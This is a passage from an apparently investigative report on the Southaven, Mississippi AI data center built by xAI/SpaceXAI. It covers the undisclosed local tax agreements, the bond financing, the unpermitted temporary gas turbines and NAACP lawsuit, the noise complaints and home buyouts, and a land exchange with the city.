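The same question applies to the additional data centers. According to Strebig, the aldermen approved the design of another one on Tulane Road in September 2026. If the existing agreements cover only particular sites, SpaceXAI would need an amendment or a new agreement to get the lower tax there. If they cover everything MZX Tech owns in the city, the total tax reduction could grow without another negotiation.

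The county supervisors and the Southaven aldermen almost certainly voted on the December agreement, since the MDA's records list both bodies as parties and the state's approval is supposed to be the final step. The records do not give the dates or results of the local votes. If those votes came before the state's approval, they also came before the public announcement of the $20 billion project.

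### What officials have not disclosed

The AP's report in Newsday described the local taxes as "substantially reduced" but gave no percentage. In July 2026, Lin reported that Madison County, where Amazon is building, was the only Mississippi county to have published estimates of a data center's fee-in-lieu payments. DeSoto County had therefore published none more than six months after the state approved its first agreement with MZX Tech.

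The situation does not seem to have changed by the fall. In November, Harress wrote that details of data center deals in Mississippi "remain hidden from the public," linking to a March 6, 2026 article in the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, about xAI's Southaven project. Harress had also asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator about one of the newly planned data centers, and none of them answered.

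Companies may have good reasons to keep private what they paid for chips or how a building is laid out. Those reasons are much weaker for a tax percentage and an end date, both of which Southaven has published for another company.

### Southaven's 2019 agreement with Medline

In December 2019, Southaven's aldermen considered a fee-in-lieu agreement with Medline Industries, a medical supply company that planned a warehouse in the city. The public packet for the meeting, the City of Southaven's *Meeting of the Mayor and Board of Aldermen* (2019), includes the draft. It shows how such a contract can work and what the same city and county were willing to accept. However, it is not a copy of xAI's contract, and Medline qualified through a program for health care companies that has a lower investment minimum.

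The draft also seems to come from a template. One clause about the medical warehouse refers to "senior living residents on the Project Site," which must be left over from a contract for a retirement home. If local lawyers used a similar template for MZX Tech, many of the clauses could be the same.

Medline was to pay one-third of the normal tax, the legal minimum, for 15 years. The agreement covered both original and replacement equipment, and the ten-year limit applied separately to each item. The same terms would later be very valuable to a company replacing AI chips, which wear out much faster than warehouse shelving and conveyor belts.

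The city and county also made the low rate depend on results. Medline committed to 450 full-time jobs and $46 million of investment, and the local governments would check both five years after the warehouse was complete:

- At 90 percent or more of each commitment, the company would keep paying one-third of the tax.
- Between 70 and 90 percent, the payment would rise according to a formula, one-third divided by the fraction of the commitment achieved.
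- Below 70 percent, the local governments could suspend the reduction and charge the full tax until the company caught up.

With 360 jobs, for example, Medline would have reached 80 percent of its target. It would then have paid about 42 percent of the normal tax (one-third divided by 0.8) instead of 33 percent.

Section 27-31-104 permits such conditions but does not require them, and xAI's agreements probably do not include any. Lin reported that Madison County was the only county in Mississippi to tie the fee-in-lieu percentage to specific benchmarks. Medline's draft is a counterexample, so Lin presumably meant only data centers. If Lin is right about data centers, Southaven and DeSoto County demanded job and investment targets for a $46 million warehouse but set no comparable sliding rate for a $20 billion data center.

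Even Medline's conditions would protect the public less well if they applied to xAI. The penalties affected only payments after the five-year check, so a company that missed its targets would not have to repay the earlier discount under those clauses. This matters less for a warehouse, which holds its value and keeps generating tax. Servers have a working life of about five years, so xAI could have received nearly all of the tax savings on its first set before the check.

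Two other clauses in the Medline draft would help the local governments if MZX Tech's agreements also contain them. One turns unpaid amounts into a tax lien, a legal claim on the property, so the county could pursue the building and equipment in Southaven even if MZX Tech had little money and its parent had given no guarantee. The other lets the local governments end the reduction if operations stop for 12 consecutive months.

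The Medline draft has looser transfer rules than the state exemption. The company could transfer the agreement to another eligible business by giving prompt notice, without prior approval.

### What the reduction could be worth

Property tax on servers shrinks as they age. Under the Medline draft, the assessor would follow the state's appraisal manual, which accounts for depreciation, and could also reduce the value of equipment that had become obsolete. The table below makes the simpler assumption that $1 billion of servers loses a fifth of its original value each year. It applies the fiscal 2026 rate and the one-third floor.

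| Year | True value | Full tax | Payment at one-third | Tax waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $18.2 million | $6.1 million | $12.1 million |
| 2 | $800 million | $14.5 million | $4.8 million | $9.7 million |
| 3 | $600 million | $10.9 million | $3.6 million | $7.3 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $7.3 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 5 | $200 million | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
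| Total | | $54.5 million | $18.2 million | $36.4 million |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Over the five years, xAI would pay about as much as a company without an agreement would pay in the first year. The first three years would account for about 80 percent of the waived tax.

If the equipment is worth $15 billion, the middle estimate, the full property tax would be about $818 million over five years. The local governments would waive about $545 million of that if they charged the minimum of one-third. The waived amount is a little over half of the estimated $1.05 billion in state sales tax on the same equipment, so the local agreements could be the second-largest public contribution to the project.

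The longer-term cost depends heavily on terms officials have not disclosed. The next table assumes that xAI replaces all $15 billion of equipment every five years at the same price. It leaves out the land and building.

| Length of agreement | Tax waived if xAI pays one-third | Tax waived if xAI pays one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $1.09 billion | $0.82 billion |
| 15 years | $1.64 billion | $1.23 billion |
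| 30 years | $3.27 billion | $2.45 billion |

The replacement assumption is as generous here as it was for the state exemption, and the 30-year row in particular is not a forecast. Comparing the rows is still useful, because extending the agreement from 15 years to 30 doubles the amount waived, a much bigger difference than that between a one-third and a one-half payment. To judge the deal, a resident would need to know the end date at least as much as the percentage.

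xAI's payments also depend on the assessor's valuations. If xAI persuaded the county to value $15 billion of new equipment 10 percent lower, its first payment would fall by about $9 million, even at the one-third floor. In 2026, Amazon appealed Madison County's valuation of five data center buildings, and the county board sided with its assessor, according to *Madison County Rejects Amazon's Valuation Appeal for Canton Data Centers* (Ireland, 2026). Under the Medline draft, the company kept the right to make the same kind of appeal.

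### Revenue for the city, county and schools

Even a heavily discounted property tax payment could be a lot of money for Southaven. Property taxes provide about 75 percent of a typical Mississippi county's revenue, according to Mississippi State University Extension figures that Lin cites, and few local taxpayers own property as valuable as a data center full of AI chips.

State and local officials do not appear to have published a forecast of what xAI will pay. The AP reported that Reeves predicted at the announcement that tax revenue would support public services, but its story gave no amount. DeSoto County News' *Southaven mayor, board review budget, development projects, and community updates* (2026) reports that city officials discussed their partnership with SpaceXAI and the noise from its operations while reviewing the fiscal 2027 budget, but it contains no estimate of the company's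 taxes. Officials in neighboring Shelby County, Tennessee, projected that xAI could pay almost $28 million in county property taxes, according to the Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*.

The formula gives a rough idea of the scale. If $15 billion of new equipment were on the tax roll at once and xAI paid one-third, the first annual payment would be about $91 million:

- $35 million for the DeSoto County schools and the community college
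- $30 million for Southaven
- $26 million for the county

Southaven's share would equal a quarter of the city's $121 million budget for fiscal 2026. The first payment would probably be smaller, because xAI is unlikely to have installed everything by a single assessment date.

The money may also take time to arrive. Under the Medline draft, reduced payments apply from the January 1 after the project is complete, and each year's payment is due the following February. If MZX Tech has the same terms and MACROHARDRR opened in February 2026 as planned, the first reduced payment would cover 2027 and come due on February 1, 2028. The company could choose an earlier start if the assessor found that the building or its equipment was already taxable. The delay might explain why Southaven's budget discussion in 2026 did not include a windfall.

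The payments would then fall quickly unless xAI kept buying equipment. Under the same assumptions, Southaven's $30 million share would shrink to about $6 million by the fifth year, then rise sharply again if the company replaced its chips. A city that hired police officers or a school district that hired teachers based on the first payment would have trouble keeping them.

A fixed annual payment would reduce that risk, and Section 27-31-104 allows one if it is at least one-third of the normal tax. A fixed payment of $91 million a year would bring in about $455 million over five years, compared with $273 million from a payment that fell with the value of the servers. xAI would have had less reason to agree to a fixed payment, and the public documents do not show whether the city and county asked for one.

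## The power plant: bonds, turbines and permits

The tax breaks on MACROHARDRR's chips are worth little unless xAI can power them. The company considered the grid too slow, so it decided to generate its own electricity from natural gas in Southaven. Mississippi approved up to $600 million in bonds for the plant, but an xAI company supplies the money, so the bonds probably cost the public little. The plant's noise and pollution have been a greater burden on its neighbors. For more than a year it has run on trailer-mounted turbines without an air permit, and in October 2026 a federal judge rejected the exemption that the state had given the turbines.

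### The Stanton Road site

MZX Tech, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, owns the plant and its land at 2875 Stanton Road South, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in a federal lawsuit over the turbines. The complaint describes MZX Tech as a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. In the summer of 2025, Mayor Musselwhite said xAI would reuse this old Duke Energy site.

The MDA's records don't include the date or price of the purchase. Earthjustice says the company began installing turbines at the site on August 1, 2025, so the company must have controlled it by then.

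So far the plant has mainly served Tennessee. It powers Colossus 2, on the Memphis side of the state line, and Strebig reports that it is also expected to supply future data centers on both sides. MACROHARDRR was still under construction in September 2026. By then, Southaven residents had lived beside the turbines for a year, while the data center using the electricity was in Tennessee, on another county's tax roll. DeSoto County can tax the plant itself, probably at the reduced rate.

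The permanent plant will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, about 60 percent of the 2 gigawatts the governor's office announced for the whole cluster. On an August 2026 earnings call, Strebig reports, Musk said SpaceX wanted 20 gigawatts for its data centers by 2027, with 15 coming directly from a "power plant." Those 15 gigawatts would be more than twelve times the capacity the state has permitted at Stanton Road.

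### How the $600 million in bonds works

Under the plan that the Mississippi Development Authority approved on October 14, 2025, the Mississippi Business Finance Corporation can issue the bonds for MZX Tech's plant, and X.AI, LLC would buy them. In a typical arrangement of this kind, the money would move in four steps:

1. The corporation issues the bonds, and X.AI, LLC pays for them.
2. The corporation makes that money available to MZX Tech, which spends it on the plant.
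3. MZX Tech repays the debt with interest.
4. The corporation passes the payments on to X.AI, LLC, the bondholder.

X.AI, LLC, a Musk company, supplies the $600 million and is due to get it back. If MZX Tech failed to repay, X.AI, LLC would bear the loss, not Mississippi taxpayers. The state provides its legal authority but no cash, so it would be wrong to call the money a grant and misleading to call it a public loan.

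Tax savings probably explain why a company would lend money to its own subsidiary through a public body. Mississippi can exempt what a company buys with the proceeds of such bonds from sales and use tax. On the full $600 million, that would save the company $42 million at the general rate, or $9 million if the state would otherwise have taxed the turbines at the lower machinery rate. Bond financing can also reduce local property tax, although MZX Tech's agreements with the city and county may have made that unnecessary.

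These savings may overlap with the data center exemption, because the state can waive the tax on a turbine only once. The bonds could still have been useful to xAI, both because they might cover power equipment outside the data center certification and because the MDA approved them almost two months before it considered accepting MZX Tech as a data center enterprise.

The bonds were probably not meant to lower borrowing costs through a federal tax break. Many tax-exempt private bonds need a share of a limited state quota, known as volume cap. The Mississippi Development Authority agenda for the same meeting listed a volume cap allocation for a waste company's bonds but none for MZX Tech's. Federal law also generally denies the tax exemption to a bondholder related to the project's main user.

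Other companies have used the same arrangement. At that meeting the board also considered bonds of up to $60 million for the solar power company MS Solar 5, LLC, with MS Solar 5 Affiliate, LLC as the proposed buyer.

It is unclear whether the corporation ever issued MZX Tech's bonds. The minutes record only the approval of an amount "not to exceed" $600 million, and companies often draw on such bonds in stages as they build. No second round of bonds for the plant seems to have become public. One might be needed, because $600 million spread over 1.2 gigawatts is $500 per kilowatt, which is low for a new gas plant. Either the bonds were meant to finance only part of the project, or xAI had a smaller plant in mind in October 2025.

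### Temporary turbines without an air permit

In July 2025, before the first turbines arrived, the state's environmental regulator, MDEQ, told xAI that they would not need air permits. It considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would run for less than 12 months. The agency wrote that the exemption was "contingent" on both conditions, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026).

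Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, replied that no such exemption exists. Patrick Anderson, one of the lawyers, said that turbines require air permits "whatever you want to call them," according to a story carried by DeSoto County News.

MDEQ's exemption set a time limit for each turbine but didn't cap how many xAI could install. The company initially brought in 18, then kept adding more without telling the state beforehand. Gizmodo reported, citing emails the law center obtained, that 19 of them arrived between late March and early May 2026. The NAACP counted 57 by mid-May, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

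| Date | Temporary turbines at Stanton Road | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | Rozier's report |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | MDEQ |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | NAACP court filing |
| July 2026 | 69 | MDEQ order |

When the turbine count reached 46, MDEQ said xAI did not have to notify it about additional "temporary-mobile" turbines. Asked whether there was a maximum, the agency told Mississippi Today it was "evaluating the situation."

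The lack of a maximum mattered because of the turbines' combined capacity. The first 27 could generate at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. If the later ones were similar, all 69 could produce nearly 1.3 gigawatts. The company would then have assembled a temporary plant without an air permit, even though it was at least as large as the permanent plant for which the state required one.

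### The July 2026 removal order

On July 30, 2026, MDEQ announced an agreed schedule for retiring all 69 units. The company, by then part of SpaceX, had to start on August 18, retire most of them by April 2027 and shut down the last by July 14, 2027.

The order also let thirteen turbines run past the 12-month limit, three of them by as much as five months. Rozier reports that SpaceXAI had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying its permanent turbines. MDEQ declined to explain its decision beyond what was in the order.

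The agency dropped the 12-month limit, one of its two conditions for the exemption, for those 13 turbines. The limit still applied to the others, but it ran separately for each turbine, so one that started in July 2026 could run until July 2027, even though the first ones had started in August 2025. The company could get almost two years of "temporary" power from one site while most of its turbines stayed within the limit.

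SpaceXAI presented the schedule as progress, saying it was "rapidly removing these mobile turbines" as permanent power became available and investing in new emission controls for them. MDEQ was stricter about water. In November, it released details of penalties for starting data center construction without the required permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

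### The NAACP's air pollution lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued X.AI Corp. and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before anyone builds a stationary source that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The groups say in their complaint that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times that threshold. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and breathing problems, and the plant would probably be their largest industrial source in greater Memphis.

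A permit would have recorded these emissions and required xAI to install the "best available control technology," a standard that regulators set case by case. The NAACP's central complaint is that xAI avoided this requirement by never applying for a permit for the turbines.

The case therefore depends heavily on whether a turbine on a parked trailer is stationary. The NAACP cites a federal emission standard under which a gas turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability." The company replied that it had relied on MDEQ's advice that the turbines were mobile.

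Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the case on October 30, 2026. She accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the court did not have to follow that position, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted in its own air quality plan. She also rejected the company's argument that the Constitution bars private groups from bringing such suits.

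Reports of the ruling differ in emphasis. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* reported that the judge had found that construction of the plant "likely violated" state air regulations. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a secondhand account, stressed that she had decided only the motion to dismiss. Both can be right, since the court rejected the exemption as grounds for dismissing the case but has not yet held the company liable.

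In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened a data center running Grok systems that the military needs. Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The company similarly told the federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

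The financial penalties might matter little to a company of this size. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to about $45 million. The total could be far higher if the court counted each turbine or each breached requirement separately. An order to stop the turbines would be more disruptive, because it could cut off power to Colossus 2 before the permanent plant was ready. The NAACP asked for such an emergency order in May, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. The turbines were still running when the state set its schedule for removing them at the end of July.

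The alleged pollution has grown with the number of turbines. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, by the October ruling the alleged emissions were more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

The permanent plant went through the normal permitting process, though quickly. The state released a draft permit on January 16, 2026, and held a public hearing in Southaven on February 17. More than 200 residents came and nobody spoke in favor, according to the NAACP (2026). The Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board unanimously approved the permit on March 10, three weeks after the hearing.

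The NAACP objected to the date and place of the vote as well as the result. March 10 was an election day, and the board met in Jackson, almost three hours from Southaven.

The permit allows MZX Tech to install 41 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, or about 29 megawatts each. It requires emission controls, and the company has to model the plant's pollution to show that it will not violate air quality standards. Citing figures from the permit application, Floodlight reports in *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* that the turbines could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year. They could also emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases, roughly what a million cars produce.

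A permit can make a large difference to how much a power plant pollutes. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines could emit about 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt each year. The permanent plant could emit about 1.1 tons per megawatt of all the pollutants in Floodlight's total combined. Both figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements, and they come from opposing sides. But the gap is large enough to support both the NAACP's argument that skipping the permit had real consequences for the neighbors and the company's claim that the permanent plant will be much cleaner than what it replaces.

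Brent Mayo, who represented xAI at the March meeting, told the board that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law," the Mississippi Free Press reported. He said xAI had worked closely on it with MDEQ and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. State regulators agreed that the plant would comply with all air quality standards. Residents doubted that the company would follow the permit's terms, given its record with the temporary turbines. Jason Haley, who lives in the neighborhood next to the plant, said the only way to reach xAI was through the mayor.

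The NAACP and other groups appealed on April 9. They argued that MDEQ should have required xAI to obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other nearby sources that make up for some of the new pollution. DeSoto County officially meets federal air standards, but the NAACP says the Memphis area as a whole currently fails the smog standard. According to the NAACP's complaint, Mississippi's rules require offsets wherever actual pollution exceeds a standard, whatever the area's official designation.

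The board heard testimony on November 9 and 10, 2026, and upheld its permit (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The regulator was ruling on its own decision, as the Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* noted, so the outcome is weaker evidence of the offset argument's strength than a court's judgment would be. The ruling does remove one obstacle to the permanent turbines, and with it one reason for keeping the temporary ones.

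### The health impact analysis

An independent analysis dated February 13, 2026, four days before the Southaven hearing, estimated the health effects of fine particles from the permanent turbines. People can breathe these particles deep into their lungs. According to the NAACP, the health damage would be $30 million to $44 million a year, and risk would increase measurably as far away as Germantown, a Tennessee suburb east of Memphis.

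Estimates like this usually put a dollar value on illness and early death, so the total is not a government expense. It also depends on assumptions about emissions, wind and the value of a life, and small changes in any of them can change it substantially. But the analysis covers the cleaner, permitted plant and leaves out a year or more of the temporary turbines' operation.

If the estimate is roughly right, the damage is large enough to matter in judging the deal. The low end of the estimate equals the $30 million that Southaven might collect in the first full year of property tax payments on $15 billion of equipment. Much of the harm would fall on Tennessee residents, who get no share of Mississippi's tax revenue.

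Steve Cohen, the congressman who represents Memphis, wrote to Mayo about the analysis on February 25. Cohen (2026) asked xAI to publish its emissions data, a list of all its existing and planned turbines with their permit status, and an explanation of why it chose its pollution controls over the alternatives. He also asked for advance notice of any new power generation. xAI does not seem to have published the turbine list. The number of temporary turbines at Stanton Road roughly doubled in the three months after the letter.

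### Noise and the offers to buy homes

Noise has been the more immediate problem for the people who live closest. Residents began complaining in the summer of 2025. That November, Musselwhite said xAI had assured him it would fix any noise issues within days, but in February reporters could still clearly hear the hum near homes less than a mile from the plant, according to Mississippi Today (2026). By July 2026, residents were blaming the plant for migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights. The mayor suggested they "consider selling," according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*.

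Three neighbors filed their own federal class action in June on behalf of more than 10,000 people, according to a secondhand account on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *嫌数据中心发电机太吵？* (2026). They are seeking compensation for distress and lost property value. One resident reportedly measured more than 70 decibels indoors, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner.

The company denies the claims. In its July statement on the turbine schedule, it said it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines, and regularly changed how it ran the plant to reduce noise.

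In September, MZX Tech began offering to buy homes in a letter to residents of the Colonial Hills neighborhood. Ireland (2026) reported in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* that the offers were conditional on staying out of the noise lawsuit. The company wrote that it "requires property for its business purposes," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026) adds that sellers would also have to release existing claims connected to the noise suit.

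The Guardian heard a recording in which a real estate agent said the target was to buy 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. County records showed that MZX Tech had bought five homes since October 9. The company did not respond to questions about the figures, so the target is unconfirmed. At the area's average price of about $180,000, all 418 homes would cost roughly $75 million, less than half a percent of the announced $20 billion.

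Musselwhite supported the purchases, describing them in an October 1 post as part of a plan that included noise reduction and housing for incoming employees. Homes too noisy for their present owners may also be too noisy for the company's workers, unless the permanent turbines are much quieter.

For an owner who wants to leave, the offer may be better than waiting years for a verdict. It puts more pressure on those who want to stay, since the neighborhood would change if one company owned hundreds of its houses. Gavin Foust, who lives near one of the plaintiffs, told The Guardian that he would refuse the offer because it requires owners not to sue. The buyouts alone are unlikely to end the lawsuit, since 418 households would be only a small part of the class if its reported size is accurate.

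### Who pays for the electricity

xAI has promised to pay for its own power. In early March 2026, a week before the permit vote, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell attended a White House event where technology companies committed to cover the cost of the electricity their data centers use. She said that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts "as our supercomputer's primary source" and do the same for every additional data center, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

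A data center with its own plant places fewer costs on other customers, because the utility does not have to build power stations to serve it. The plant's neighbors, however, bear its pollution and noise. The word "primary" also leaves room for some grid power, which xAI may want as a backup or to cover the difference between a 1.2-gigawatt plant and a 2-gigawatt cluster. No agreement showing who would pay for a grid connection in Southaven appears to be public.

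Data centers in general have already raised household electric bills in Mississippi. The consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics estimates that the average residential customer of Entergy Mississippi, the state's largest electricity provider, was paying about $10.60 more a month in 2026 for investments to serve data centers. Earthjustice's *Mississippi “Data Center Giveaway Law” Leaves Residents in the Dark* summarizes Synapse's report and blames the 2024 law that legislators wrote for Amazon. The law limited regulators' oversight and let utilities keep their data center contracts secret.

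The summary does not mention xAI, and the timing suggests that at least part of the increase has another cause. The charges first appeared in July 2024, a year before the company started installing turbines in Southaven. Entergy says its contracts with large customers save other customers money, but Synapse could not check this because the key filings are confidential.

There is no evidence that xAI's plant has raised anyone's electricity bill. If SpaceXAI signed a contract with Entergy for grid power, residents might have no way to find out what it cost them.

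## What has been built, and the land exchange with the city

The Stanton Road power plant has been running for more than a year. xAI expected MACROHARDRR, the data center that Reeves announced, to start operating in February 2026, but it was still under construction in September. Since the announcement, SpaceX has absorbed xAI, Southaven has traded the company a police and fire training ground, and Musk has named two more data centers in the city. The company also faces possible fines for starting construction at two sites without water permits.

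### MACROHARDRR's missed opening date

xAI left itself little time. MDEQ inspectors later noted that construction at 2400 Stateline Road appeared to have started around the beginning of 2026, according to Rozier (2026), in *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*. The company would have had about two months to turn the building into a working data center. It may have meant only that a first batch of chips would be running by February.

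Work was still going on when the inspectors visited on July 16, and Strebig listed MACROHARDRR as under construction on September 4, by which time it was at least six months late.

SpaceXAI does not seem to have announced an opening since, but part of the building may have started up in the fall. In late September, Musk said SpaceXAI would switch on 660,000 more Nvidia chips in three equal batches, one that weekend, one by the end of November and one by the end of December. The schedule appears in *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), an article reposted on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives the same number and a new total of about 1.44 million chips.

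A month later, Musk said the two added Southaven data centers, Gun Range and Spam, would open at the end of November and December. If the November and December chips are going into those buildings, the September chips probably went into MACROHARDRR or Minihard, a Memphis data center also under construction at the time.

This is only an inference from matching dates. SpaceX's capacity figures are consistent with it but don't confirm it. The company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June and 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) and the company's August earnings call. At the Memphis campus's average power use per chip, 220,000 chips would need about 0.4 gigawatts, so one batch could account for the whole increase, but the new capacity could also have come from another building.

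SpaceX's figure suggests that the cluster was closer to the 2 gigawatts announced in January than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.29 gigawatts implied. But SpaceX's figure may not be comparable with Epoch AI's, because SpaceX reports "nameplate" capacity for the whole company. SpaceX expected to end the year above 2 gigawatts.

A lot of work apparently remained in early October, when SpaceX offered employees a 20 percent pay premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven. EconoTimes reported the offer, citing an internal email that Business Insider had reviewed.

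### What SpaceX has spent, and who uses the computers

SpaceX does not appear to have disclosed how much of the $20 billion it has spent in Southaven. It reports AI spending for the company as a whole. Capital expenditure on AI was $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. On the August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) put the second-quarter figure at roughly $15.8 billion.

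The first-half total of about $23.5 billion is already more than xAI promised to invest in Southaven. But the company was also adding chips in Memphis, and the total doesn't show what share went to Mississippi. The MDA may have a better figure, because MZX Tech must file documents every year showing that it meets its investment requirement.

Progress on the building is a poor guide to the amount invested. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Memphis campus is about $38 million per megawatt, so the lower figure almost certainly excludes the chips. At the lower figure, a half-gigawatt data center would cost about $1.4 billion before servers. SpaceXAI could therefore finish the MACROHARDRR building and still have spent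 less than a tenth of the announced $20 billion.

The January announcement was about training xAI's own models, but in the second quarter SpaceX began selling computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 to outside customers, which brought in $1.6 billion of additional revenue that quarter. On the earnings call, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell named Google and Anthropic, two competing AI developers, among these customers. Morningstar reported that Anthropic's contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that computing leases also helped raise SpaceX's AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter.

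SpaceX has not said whether it will rent out MACROHARDRR. Renting it out would not endanger the sales tax exemption, because the law defines a data center broadly. But it could make the income tax exemption much more valuable if MZX Tech, rather than another SpaceX company, collected the rent.

### SpaceX's absorption of xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., on February 2, 2026, less than four weeks after the governor's announcement. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the companies as "under common control" because Musk controlled both. SpaceX then listed its shares and raised about $85.7 billion in the second quarter.

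The merger probably did not require the MDA's approval, because MZX Tech kept the tax exemption and only its ultimate owner changed. The MDA's agenda for February 24, three weeks after the merger, still listed MZX Tech as the company in the second property tax agreement. MDEQ was still addressing MZX Tech in August. No request to transfer the exemption seems to have come before the MDA's board.

MZX Tech's contracts could have stricter terms than the statute. Many commercial agreements contain a change-of-control clause, which requires notice or consent when a party gets a new parent company. It is unclear whether Mississippi asked for one.

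The merger also gave residents a new source of information, because SpaceX, as a listed company, has to tell investors about significant legal risks. It disclosed the possible water fines in Southaven before MDEQ released any details.

### Trading the police and fire training center

Southaven gave MZX Tech 51 acres at 8425 Tulane Road, where the city trained its police officers and firefighters. In return, the city received 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million to build new facilities, Strebig reported, citing city documents. The 69 acres surround 20 acres that Southaven already owned, according to DeSoto County News' *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*. The new center could therefore have 89 acres.

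The exchange was separate from the tax agreements and came later. The city and company probably signed the contract in the spring or early summer of 2026, months after Reeves announced the project. DeSoto County News calls the company SpaceXAI, so its undated article must have appeared after the February merger. By mid-July, MDEQ inspectors were treating the old training ground as an MZX Tech property.

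In a post on the city's website, Mayor Musselwhite called the exchange "an unprecedented private investment in public safety facilities." He wrote that the old center worked but was "not ideal," and that a more central site would make training more efficient. He also expected modern facilities to help the city recruit police officers and firefighters.

On price alone, the mayor has a good case. The city got more land than it gave up, plus about $780,000 in cash for each acre it traded. The $40 million equals a third of Southaven's budget for fiscal 2026. The exchange also made the Tulane Road land privately owned, so the city and county can tax it, although a fee-in-lieu agreement might reduce the bill. Alderman Charlie Hoots, who later opposed the data center planned for the site, told Strebig that the company had "made an offer the city couldn't really refuse."

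The company had good reason to pay that much because the land is directly across from its power plant. Musselwhite's argument, as DeSoto County News summarized it, covered the training center but not the effect of putting another data center on the old site. The city would also have to review the company's building plans after taking its $40 million. The payment gave the aldermen a reason to want those plans to succeed, though that doesn't mean they did anything improper.

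Neither article gives a construction budget or an opening date for the new center, so residents can't tell whether $40 million will cover it or who would pay for an overrun. The articles also don't say where officers will train until it opens.

### A data center as a warehouse

On September 1, 2026, the mayor and aldermen approved two resolutions for the Tulane Road site, one combining two parcels of land and the other approving the design of a "data storage warehouse." Planning director Whitney Choat-Cook described the warehouse as roughly 660,000 square feet. The planning commission had already approved the site plans unanimously.

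The label comes from Southaven's zoning ordinance, which allows storage warehouses in industrial zones and counts "data storage" as a type of storage. A company can therefore put a data center wherever it could put a storage warehouse.

A warehouse and a data center may look alike from the street, but a large AI data center can use hundreds of megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that runs day and night. "Storage" is also an odd description of a building full of chips that train and run AI models. Venard Asongayi, the planning director in neighboring Olive Branch, told Strebig that, for this reason, the way Southaven and Memphis classify warehouses in their codes is a problem.

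Hoots cast the only vote against the design. "A lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished," he said of the company's projects. He also worried about the temporary turbines and the extra time the state had given the company to remove them. He wanted Southaven to have an ordinance on data centers because "we don't have any control of it."

The timing of the work supports his complaint. MDEQ inspectors found construction under way at the old training ground on July 16, more than six weeks before the aldermen approved the building's design. The company may have been clearing and grading the land, which might not have needed design approval, but the site had still changed before the board voted.

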